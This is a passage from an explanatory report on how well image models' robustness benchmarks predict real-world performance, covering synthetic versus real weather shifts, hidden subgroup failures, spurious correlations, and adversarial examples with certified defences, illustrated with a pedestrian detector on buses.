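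The model helps to explain some exceptions, although real photographs do not form round clouds. It assumes that the push is independent of the classifier, but an attacker who has studied the classifier can choose a push that exploits its weaknesses. Extra training data can break the same assumption in the classifier's favour if they contain information about the shift. The model also predicts exceptions when a shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise that varied across the picture in the same pattern as the pictures themselves.

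The tissue images from a new hospital showed no linear relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on these images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. A linear relation across a whole test set can also fail to hold within its subgroups.

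Where accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under shifted conditions do have a linear relationship, the company could choose the best detector for the shifted conditions by choosing the one that does best on ordinary test images. A corruption score would then add little.

### The dispute over transfer

Taori and colleagues asked whether corruption scores have any predictive value beyond that of ID accuracy. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. For models with special robustness training or extra training data, they compared effective robustness on computed corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Several models gained a lot on corruptions but almost nothing on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped across natural shifts, but the benefit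 was small. On ImageNetV2, the best such model reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion when they compared synthetic and real conditions that matched more closely. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and compared error rates on them with those on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. The table shows ResNet-50's error rates in per cent after different kinds of training. DeepAugment creates training images by passing photographs through a deliberately disrupted image-processing network, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the model.

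| Training | Computed blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

The training methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, so computed blur was a good guide to which method would help with real blur, though not to how much it would help. The best method cut the error by 20 points on computed blur and by 7 on real blur. It also cut the error from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks and colleagues call the gains on real blur and ImageNet-R a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That seems too strong, since only about a third of the gain on computed blur carried over to real blur.

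The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Real blur resembles computed blur, but ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and there is no obvious reason why learning to handle noise and blur should help with those. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix put a model 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R, so they accept that some gains transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation hardly helped with the French shopfronts, where AugMix lowered the error only from 56.7% to 55.4%.

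Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how far either conclusion generalises. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks further on new tasks, producing more than 31,000 models, and tested these on 172 pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy. On others, models with nearly identical ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, or all the models failed OOD regardless of their ID accuracy. The remaining pairs showed no clear pattern, including one made up of animal photographs from two camera locations. Higher ID accuracy never systematically went with lower OOD accuracy, so the reversal that Sanyal and colleagues describe may be uncommon in practice.

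Errors on computed corruptions correlated strongly with OOD errors across these tasks, but most of that correlation disappeared once Wenzel and colleagues adjusted for ID accuracy. The best predictor of accuracy on one real OOD dataset was accuracy on other real OOD datasets for the same task. For the bus company, this suggests that labelled photographs from a few unfamiliar towns would be better evidence of accuracy in the next town than another set of computed corruptions.

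### Street scenes in real weather

More recent studies use scenes much closer to what the bus cameras will record. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image with a category such as road, person or car. All their models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken in ordinary weather. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3 and compared each model's score on these with its score on the real bad-weather images in ACDC.

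| Computed condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other explains. This share is about 58% for the overall mean and 75% for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. The night result is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter and none of the 15 corruptions imitates a dark street with headlamps. The fog result is more worrying, because computed frost predicted performance in real fog better than computed fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real condition it represents.

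Like the correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C, the overall figure of 0.759 may partly reflect general accuracy, since the models range from UNet, a 2015 design, to much stronger networks from 2023. Agnihotri and colleagues did not adjust for accuracy in ordinary weather, an adjustment that removed most of the predictive value in Wenzel and colleagues' study. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", meaning for comparing models. That is reasonable for snow, but their results do not support it for fog or night.

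*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that gradually increases the strength of each shift, found that model rankings can change as the shift gets stronger. The same happened with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so a ranking in light fog may not hold in dense fog.

More realistic simulated weather may help benchmark scores predict accuracy in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusted its simulated rain and snow until selected image statistics fell within the range of real bad-weather photographs. The paper notes that this checks appearance and does not show that models would rank the same in real weather. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) used generative AI to change the weather in street scenes. Its images were closer to real ACDC images than earlier synthetic sets were in most conditions,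 but an older method did better at night.

Realism can also help with one task and not another. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) describes a program that adds wet surfaces as well as falling rain. Training on its images improved segmentation in real rain, but none of the rainy training sets consistently improved object detection, the task on the buses.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on ACDC without further training. The ranking hardly changed, with only the third and fourth detectors swapping places. But YOLO11m, the best in both settings, found 55% of the labelled people in clear daytime images, 45% in fog and 36% at night. However, its average score over people, cars, buses and trucks did not fall in fog. The daytime and bad-weather images come from different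 datasets, so the weather may not be the only cause of these changes.

### Ranking models and estimating an error rate

Knowing that YOLO11m would probably stay in first place would have helped a company choose a detector, but the company could not have predicted from this that the detector would miss nearly two-thirds of the labelled people at night. That figure also differs from the miss rate in the trust claim, because it counts people in single images, while a bus camera records each pedestrian many times during an encounter.

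Even a perfect correlation between miss rates in simulated and real fog is not enough to predict how many pedestrians a detector will miss in real fog. Suppose three detectors miss 0.5, 1 and 1.5 pedestrians in 10,000 in simulated fog, and 5, 10 and 15 in 10,000 in real fog. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is the same in both conditions. But the first detector, which meets the company's limit of 1 in 10,000 in simulated fog, misses five times as many pedestrians in real fog as the limit allows.

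The correlation does justify screening. A company with 20 candidate networks could reasonably drop the ones that do worst in simulated snow before paying for a winter of filming. It would have much less reason to drop networks based on their results in simulated fog.

A fitted line predicts an actual accuracy, which a correlation alone does not. If the company had results in real fog for many older detectors, it could fit a line and predict a new detector's accuracy in fog. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the line predicts accuracy to within one percentage point. That is impressive for comparing classifiers, but an error of one percentage point is a difference of 100 misses in 10,000 cases.

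Small errors in the fitted line also matter more at very low miss rates. With an offset of zero and a slope of 1, a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 on clear days would also miss 1 in 10,000 in fog. With a slope of 0.9, it would miss about 4 in 10,000. The company would have to estimate the slope very precisely and assume that the line stays straight at accuracies well above those of most models used to fit it.

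The new detector might also follow a different trend. Miller and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different trend on the wildlife photographs from networks trained on those photographs alone. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) studied models whose OOD accuracy is higher than the usual trend predicts, including versions of CLIP, and found no single measurement that consistently explained OOD accuracy across models and shifts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared differently trained networks and found that their ranking under natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, though two of the three training methods had only one run each in that test.

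Images made by generative models have a similar limit. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) tested networks trained only on such images and found that their error on new generated images at least roughly predicted their error on real photographs. But another network could tell the generated images from the real ones with very high confidence, even though people find this hard. A detector could therefore respond to differences that the company's engineers cannot see, and could pass every generated test but still do badly on real photographs.

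## How average accuracy can hide failures on particular groups of images

Photographs of real fog are better evidence than simulated fog, but a single score on them averages over everyone pictured. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a detector could miss every wheelchair user and still find 99% of pedestrians. Failures like this often come from spurious correlations, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

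### How a model learns a shortcut

Training strengthens a network's response to any feature that reduces its error on the training images, whether or not the feature is part of the object. Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model can score well on other X-rays from the same collection but miss the patients who need it most, whose collapsed lungs nobody has noticed yet.

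*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) includes a common wildlife example about birds and their backgrounds. Suppose a training set has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and 95% of each are on their usual background. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the photographs right but misclassifies all 50 birds on unusual backgrounds. On photographs from a region where half the birds are on unusual backgrounds, its accuracy falls to 50%. This is covariate shift, because a duck in a field is still a waterbird. P(Y | X), the probability of label Y given the whole image X, stays the same, but P(Y | background), which the classifier relied on, has changed.

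Blurring the photographs or adding noise would not reveal the problem, because the lake would still be behind the duck. Blur also destroys small details, such as the shape of a beak, before it destroys a large area of blue. The background classifier might keep its 95% accuracy at a severity where a classifier that had learned to recognize beaks fails, and a corruption benchmark would then wrongly rank the background classifier higher.

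*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In a diversity shift, the new images have features that the training images lacked, such as a different drawing style. In a correlation shift, features seen in training appear with different labels. Blur and noise change how a picture looks but not which backgrounds appear with which birds, so they don't produce a correlation shift.

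Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, tests for this kind of failure. Its makers tied the colour to the label and then reversed the relation in some of the images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods were accurate on images with the usual relation and did badly on those where it was reversed, although the digits had the same shapes in both groups.

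### Searching for the images that an average hides

Researchers knew which shortcut to test in Colored MNIST because it had been added deliberately, but nobody has a list of the shortcuts in ordinary photographs. Accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, offered some reassurance. If the better models owed their lead to harmful shortcuts, they would not keep doing better on OOD images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that reasoning with a search method called OODSelect.

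They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings. For every model and every OOD image they recorded a 1 if the model was right and a 0 if it was wrong. OODSelect then looks for a set of S images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse:

choose s to minimise corr(ID accuracy, Z·s / S)

Here Z is the table of ones and zeros, s marks each image as in or out of the set, and Z·s / S is each model's accuracy on the chosen images. The method applies the probit transform to both accuracies before it computes the correlation. The possible sets are too numerous to try them all, so the algorithm gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, adds a penalty if the weights do not total S, and adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the correlation.

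Average accuracy can hide a model's failures on a particular group of images. Suppose three models classify 100 photographs from a new place, 80 taken in daylight and 20 at night with an infrared camera.

| | ID accuracy | Right in daylight (of 80) | Right at night (of 20) | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 48 | 12 | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 58 | 9 | 67% |
| Model C | 90% | 68 | 6 | 74% |

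Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher overall out-of-distribution accuracy, but the model that is most accurate overall is the least accurate on night photographs. OODSelect would find the 20 night photographs without any information about when they were taken.

On real data, Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table gives some of their results using two measures of correlation. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation can depend heavily on a few extreme models. The rank (Spearman) correlation is less sensitive to them because it uses only the order of the models.

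| OOD test set | Pearson, all images | Images selected | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 50,000 of 71,433 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
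| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Terra Incognita consists of animal photographs from automatic cameras. The models were trained on photographs from three locations and tested on photographs from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all the test images and −0.77 over a selected 1,000 of them (16%). The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The rank correlation for the selected images is only −0.22, so a few unusual models probably account for much of the −0.77. The selected set of 1,500 images is better evidence, because the correlation and the rank correlation are both clearly negative.

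The chest X-rays gave the strongest result. Models trained on four collections classified X-rays from another hospital system as normal or abnormal. Salaudeen and colleagues highlight a correlation of 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 over 55,000 images, about three-quarters of it. Their detailed results list −0.46 for that size, with a standard error of 0.14, which puts the two figures about one standard error apart. At 50,000 images, the reversal is strong on both measures.

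In PACS, models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches. The largest set that met the threshold had only 250 images, and its rank correlation was positive. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that a selection this small may be too noisy to be informative.

### Whether a search can always find a bad subset

Anyone who searches thousands of images for a bad pattern will usually find one. Out of 6,122 photographs, there will be a few hundred that weaker models happened to get right and stronger models got wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select images, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% to compute the final correlations. A pattern due to luck in the first group of models should disappear in the last, but in most of the datasets it remained. In a stricter check on the chest X-rays, they used different architecture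 families for selection and testing, and the pattern weakened but did not disappear.

They also drew random sets of each size as a control. On the chest X-rays, random sets of 5,000 images or more had correlations of about 0.85, like the full set, so using fewer images does not cause a reversal. This control is necessary but doesn't answer the objection, since nobody would expect the correlation to reverse in a random set.

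A further comparison tested whether OODSelect was only finding difficult pictures. It used the images that the most models got wrong, and the correlation on these was usually near zero. Choosing the images that looked least like the training images did not work either, and often gave positive correlations. A bus company therefore can't find its detector's hidden failures just by collecting odd-looking scenes.

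These controls make luck an unlikely explanation for the chest X-ray result, but they don't show that shortcuts are the cause. Labelling errors could produce the same pattern. If an X-ray of a healthy chest is labelled "abnormal", a model that correctly calls it healthy is marked wrong. More accurate models would be marked wrong on such images more often, and so would new models that took no part in the selection. The comparison with the most-misclassified images doesn't rule out labelling errors, because there is hardly any variation to correlate when almost every model gets an image wrong, and mislabelled images need not be among the ones that most models miss.

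The size of a selected set can also mislead. Suppose we add 60 photographs that all three models get right to the 20 night photographs in the invented example. The models' scores become 72, 69 and 66 out of 80, and the correlation between these scores and ID accuracy is still −1. The set is four times as large, but the models with higher ID accuracy still do worse only on the original 20 photographs. A search for a large set can likewise increase its size by including harmless images.

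Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest sets of images that met the −0.3 correlation threshold. At a correlation of −0.3, in-distribution accuracy explains only about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the selected images, which is far too little to show that the best model is the worst. The 6% comes from PACS, where the rank correlation was positive.

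Salaudeen and colleagues tested new models on the selected images but did not test any models on new images of the same kind. Their results show that certain X-rays are difficult for many models, but not that a hospital could recognise another such X-ray in advance. There is some evidence that the selected X-rays have features in common, since one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was present in 68% of them and 61% of the full set, and the proportions by sex and race also differed. For everyday photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common. The answers for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible, but those for VLCS, a set of photographs of everyday objects, included the implausible "x-ray or radiographic". They do not consider this method reliable.

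A buyer who has to choose one model for a whole new hospital would still do best with the one that has the highest average accuracy there. The published abstract of Salaudeen and colleagues concludes, fairly cautiously, that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of images. The chest X-ray result alone is enough to support that conclusion.

### Test sets in which shortcuts do no harm

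A test set can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in that test set. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular out-of-distribution test sets don't meet this condition. They call such benchmarks misspecified, meaning that they don't test what their designers intended.

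To see what the condition requires, suppose that one classifier in the bird example uses only the background, and another uses only body shape and is right 85% of the time on every group of images.

| Birds on their usual background | Background classifier | Body-shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training source) | 95% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 85% |
| 5% | 5% | 85% |

In a new place where 90% of the birds are on their usual background, the background classifier loses five points but stays ahead. A researcher would see accuracy on the line and might conclude that shortcuts were not a problem. The background classifier falls behind only when the share drops below 85%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same four researchers, gives the general condition for this change in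 ranking. The spurious correlation in the test data must either be reversed, as in the last row, or carry a sufficiently weaker signal, as in the row above it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions, but most of the leading OOD datasets they checked still showed it. To build better tests, they suggest looking for unplanned events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

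The argument helps to explain an awkward result in domain generalisation, the field that tries to make models work on kinds of data absent from their training. Researchers had invented many methods for making models ignore unreliable features. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven collections of datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best of them. If the shortcuts still worked in the test data, removing them would not have improved accuracy. Some of the methods may also have failed to remove the shortcuts, and those tests could not distinguish between the two explanations.

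Stanford HAI reports the researchers' advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is a sensible first filter, but the absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also gave a poor fit to a line, and noise does not change the relation between birds and backgrounds. The OODSelect results for chest X-rays and camera traps suggest that some natural test sets contain harmful shifts that affect only a minority of their images. This weakens the argument that harmful shifts may be rare in life because natural test sets rarely contain them.

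The reversal that Sanyal and colleagues found with noisy data can occur without a shortcut if some training labels are wrong and the images contain many irrelevant details, or nuisance features. To fit a wrong label, a network must use something other than the object, so it may give small weights to many of these details. The weights do little harm while the details vary as they did in training. But if 1,000 details each have a weight of 0.01 and a new camera shifts each detail by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the network's output changes by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to reverse a decision. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under such conditions. They also found that larger datasets don't solve the problem and can make it worse. The bus company therefore has a reason to spend money on checking labels as well as on collecting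 more footage.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text, which may include enough ducks in fields for the models to recognize them. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the images that OODSelect had chosen and found that accuracy on these images rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The models either had not trained specifically on either set of images or may have seen both on the web, so the split between ID and OOD does not apply to them.

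In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in these models. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that leads a model to say it is raining on a sunny day. For each error, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models' accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower when the feature was present.

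The researchers tested 15 models on the resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse. On the 124 original images, no model scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The scores are this low partly because the researchers chose questions that a strong model had got wrong. On the generated images, which are a somewhat fairer test, o4-mini scored 51.5% and o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 82.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Companies have since replaced the leading models in this test, so the scores do not describe current systems.

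Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its score on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by about two points. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures of some shortcuts raised its accuracy on shortcuts it had not seen from 35.2% to 78.4%. So training on known shortcuts can also make a model less easily misled by unknown ones. But the same training lowered the model's overall performance by about 14 points, perhaps because many shortcuts usually give the right answer.

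A larger and more recent study used models that match images to captions. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 of them by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (images in g classified correctly / images in g)

In the UrbanCars test, models classify cars as urban or country types. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, together with an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two types of car, two backgrounds and two types of object make eight groups. The rank correlation between overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the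 last model must have been relying on the surroundings rather than the car.

On a simpler test, hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the correlation was 0.68, so overall accuracy is not always a poor guide. UrbanCars is also artificial and includes combinations rarely seen in real life, such as a cow beside a sports car in a city. But the study shows that two models a buyer would consider equally good can differ by 55 points in worst-group accuracy. Bigger models were no safer, since increasing model size alone raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and lowered it in 13. Models trained on carefully filtered data tended to do better.

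### What to report besides the mean

The bus company's miss rate in modelled conditions, r_m, is a weighted average over groups of pedestrians as well as over weather, so a high miss rate for a group with few encounters may barely change r_m. A useful report gives the miss rate and number of encounters for each group and condition, and identifies the worst group. The table shows invented results for 200,000 encounters. The last column gives the highest miss rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence. The company's limit is 1 in 10,000.

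| Group | Encounters | Misses | Misses per 10,000 | Upper limit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 200,000 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Adults on foot, daylight | 150,000 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Adults on foot, dusk, rain or fog | 40,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Children on foot | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Wheelchair users | 2,000 | 3 | 15 | 39 |

The detector passes on the top row, but it missed 3 of 2,000 wheelchair users. If its true miss rate for wheelchair users were 1 in 10,000, it would miss three or more in only about one in 900 such tests. The company's trust claim is about pedestrians in general, so the detector could meet it while failing this group badly. If the company wants to promise wheelchair users the same protection as everyone else, it has to include that promise in the claim.

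The detector missed none of the children in the table, but 8,000 encounters are too few to rule out a miss rate of more than three times the limit. Even with no misses, the company would need about 30,000 encounters with each group to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If wheelchair users make up 1% of encounters, the company would have to record about 3 million encounters on ordinary routes, or recruit volunteers who use wheelchairs and film them.

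Small groups can also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a company tests a detector on 20 groups of 100 images, and its true accuracy is 90% in every group. The worst group will typically score about 84% by chance alone. A company that finds one low score among many groups should therefore test the detector on new images of that group before concluding that it is less accurate there.

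Reports by group also cover only the groups somebody has thought of. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a paper on unanticipated associations in vision-language models, describes finding spurious correlations in such a model as a problem that is still open, because nobody knows all of the model's biases beforehand. The company could run a search like OODSelect on its own labelled footage, look through the selected scenes for anything they share, and film more scenes of that kind. If the detector also fails on the new footage, the company has found a real group and can add a row for it to the table.

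## Why robustness to corruptions does not cover adversarial inputs

A pedestrian detector could have a low miss rate for every group of people in every kind of weather and still miss somebody because an attacker designed a pattern to defeat it. Scores on corrupted images measure how often a model fails under conditions such as fog, which occur regardless of its weaknesses, so they don't show how often it would fail if an attacker searched for those weaknesses.

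### Average error and worst-case error

Corruption tests average a model's errors over many changes to an image, while attack tests measure only the error under the worst change. Let h be the model, x an image with correct label y, and δ a change to the image. The bracket [h(x + δ) ≠ y] equals 1 if the model misclassifies the changed image and 0 otherwise.

average error = mean over images x and random changes δ of [h(x + δ) ≠ y]

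worst-case error = mean over images x of the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of [h(x + δ) ≠ y]

Suppose testers apply the same 1,000 allowed changes to each of 100 photographs, with these invented results:

| | Photographs on which some change causes an error | Harmful changes on each of those | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Model B | 5 | 400 | 2% | 5% |

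Model A has half the average error of model B, so it would score better on a corruption test. But an attacker who can choose how to change each photograph would make model A fail on all of them.

If the random changes all come from the allowed set, the worst-case error is at least as high as the average error. A high average error therefore implies a high worst-case error, but a low average error is compatible with almost any worst-case error.

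### Threat models

A worst-case error means little until somebody says which changes count. A threat model describes what an attacker can do: what they can alter, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, give a formal version for changes to an image. The allowed changes are

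S(x) = {δ : d(x, δ) ≤ ε}

where d measures the size of a change and ε is the limit. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images on which its answer stays right under every change in S(x).

Most research measures the size of an adversarial change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A common ℓ∞ limit for small images is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

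These norms are convenient but crude. Muthukumar and colleagues take a photograph of a rose hip and apply noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The photograph still shows a rose hip, but another change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. A limit high enough to include the harmless blur would therefore also include changes after which "rose hip" is the wrong answer.

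Researchers avoid this problem by setting low limits, so a typical attack test excludes dense artificial fog, which alters many values by far more than 8 steps. In practice, the corruption test and the attack test cover mostly different changes, and neither score bounds the other.

A white-box attacker has a full copy of the network, while a black-box attacker doesn't. Keeping the network secret may give little protection, because an attack prepared on one network sometimes works on another. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) found that between 5% and 98% of attacks transferred between small artificial networks, depending on how similarly the two networks arranged their internal features. Networks trained on data with strong built-in correlations arranged their features alike and shared most of their weaknesses.

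### How a model can do well in noise and still have an error nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses geometry to explain why a model with a low error rate under noise can still get an image wrong after a tiny change. An image made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a change to the image is a step away from that point. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Suppose also that a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to every number, and the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong.

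Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many numbers the image has, that part is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.1. A random number of this kind exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must lie at

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate) = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23

where Φ⁻¹ is the function behind the probit transform. The full length of the noise is much greater, about σ√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so typical noise has a length of 0.1 × 388, or about 38.8. The nearest error is some 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is, yet 99% of the noisy copies are still on the right side of the boundary.

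This is possible because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, so it doesn't move the image closer to being misclassified. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads straight to the boundary. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about 0.0006, or 0.15 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to see.

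Further improvement in noise moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand only about doubles the distance from the clean image to the decision boundary. If a company got its detector's miss rate in random noise down to the 1 in 10,000 in its trust claim, and the boundary were flat, the boundary would still be about a hundred times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is.

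The estimate works fairly well for real networks, even though their boundaries aren't flat. For several networks, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that produced 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the copies with noise of σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

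For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that a curved boundary can't do better than a flat one. If 1% of the noisy copies are errors at σ = 0.1, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The theorem doesn't set such a limit for the clean photograph from which the copies were made, so a curved boundary might still do better there.

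Ford and colleagues regard errors in noise and errors under attack as two signs of one problem, and expect a method that really moves the decision boundary away from the inputs to reduce both. They also examined several published defences that had already failed against better attacks, and found that none had improved accuracy in noise, so a quick noise test would have exposed them. This is a good argument for using noise to reject weak defences, but even if a defence passes, the boundary can still be as close as the table shows.

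### Turning accuracy under noise into a guarantee

The same formula can also be used for defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses it to prove that certain small changes to an image cannot alter a system's answer. The system, called the smoothed classifier, runs the original network, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

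Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier gives the right label on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common and second most common labels.

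The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced the observed votes. Changing the image moves the cloud of noisy copies. Among base classifiers that are right on a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a change of length L, its share of correct votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ), which stays above one half as long as L is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The real network does at least as well, so it also keeps its majority within that limit, regardless of how it works inside.

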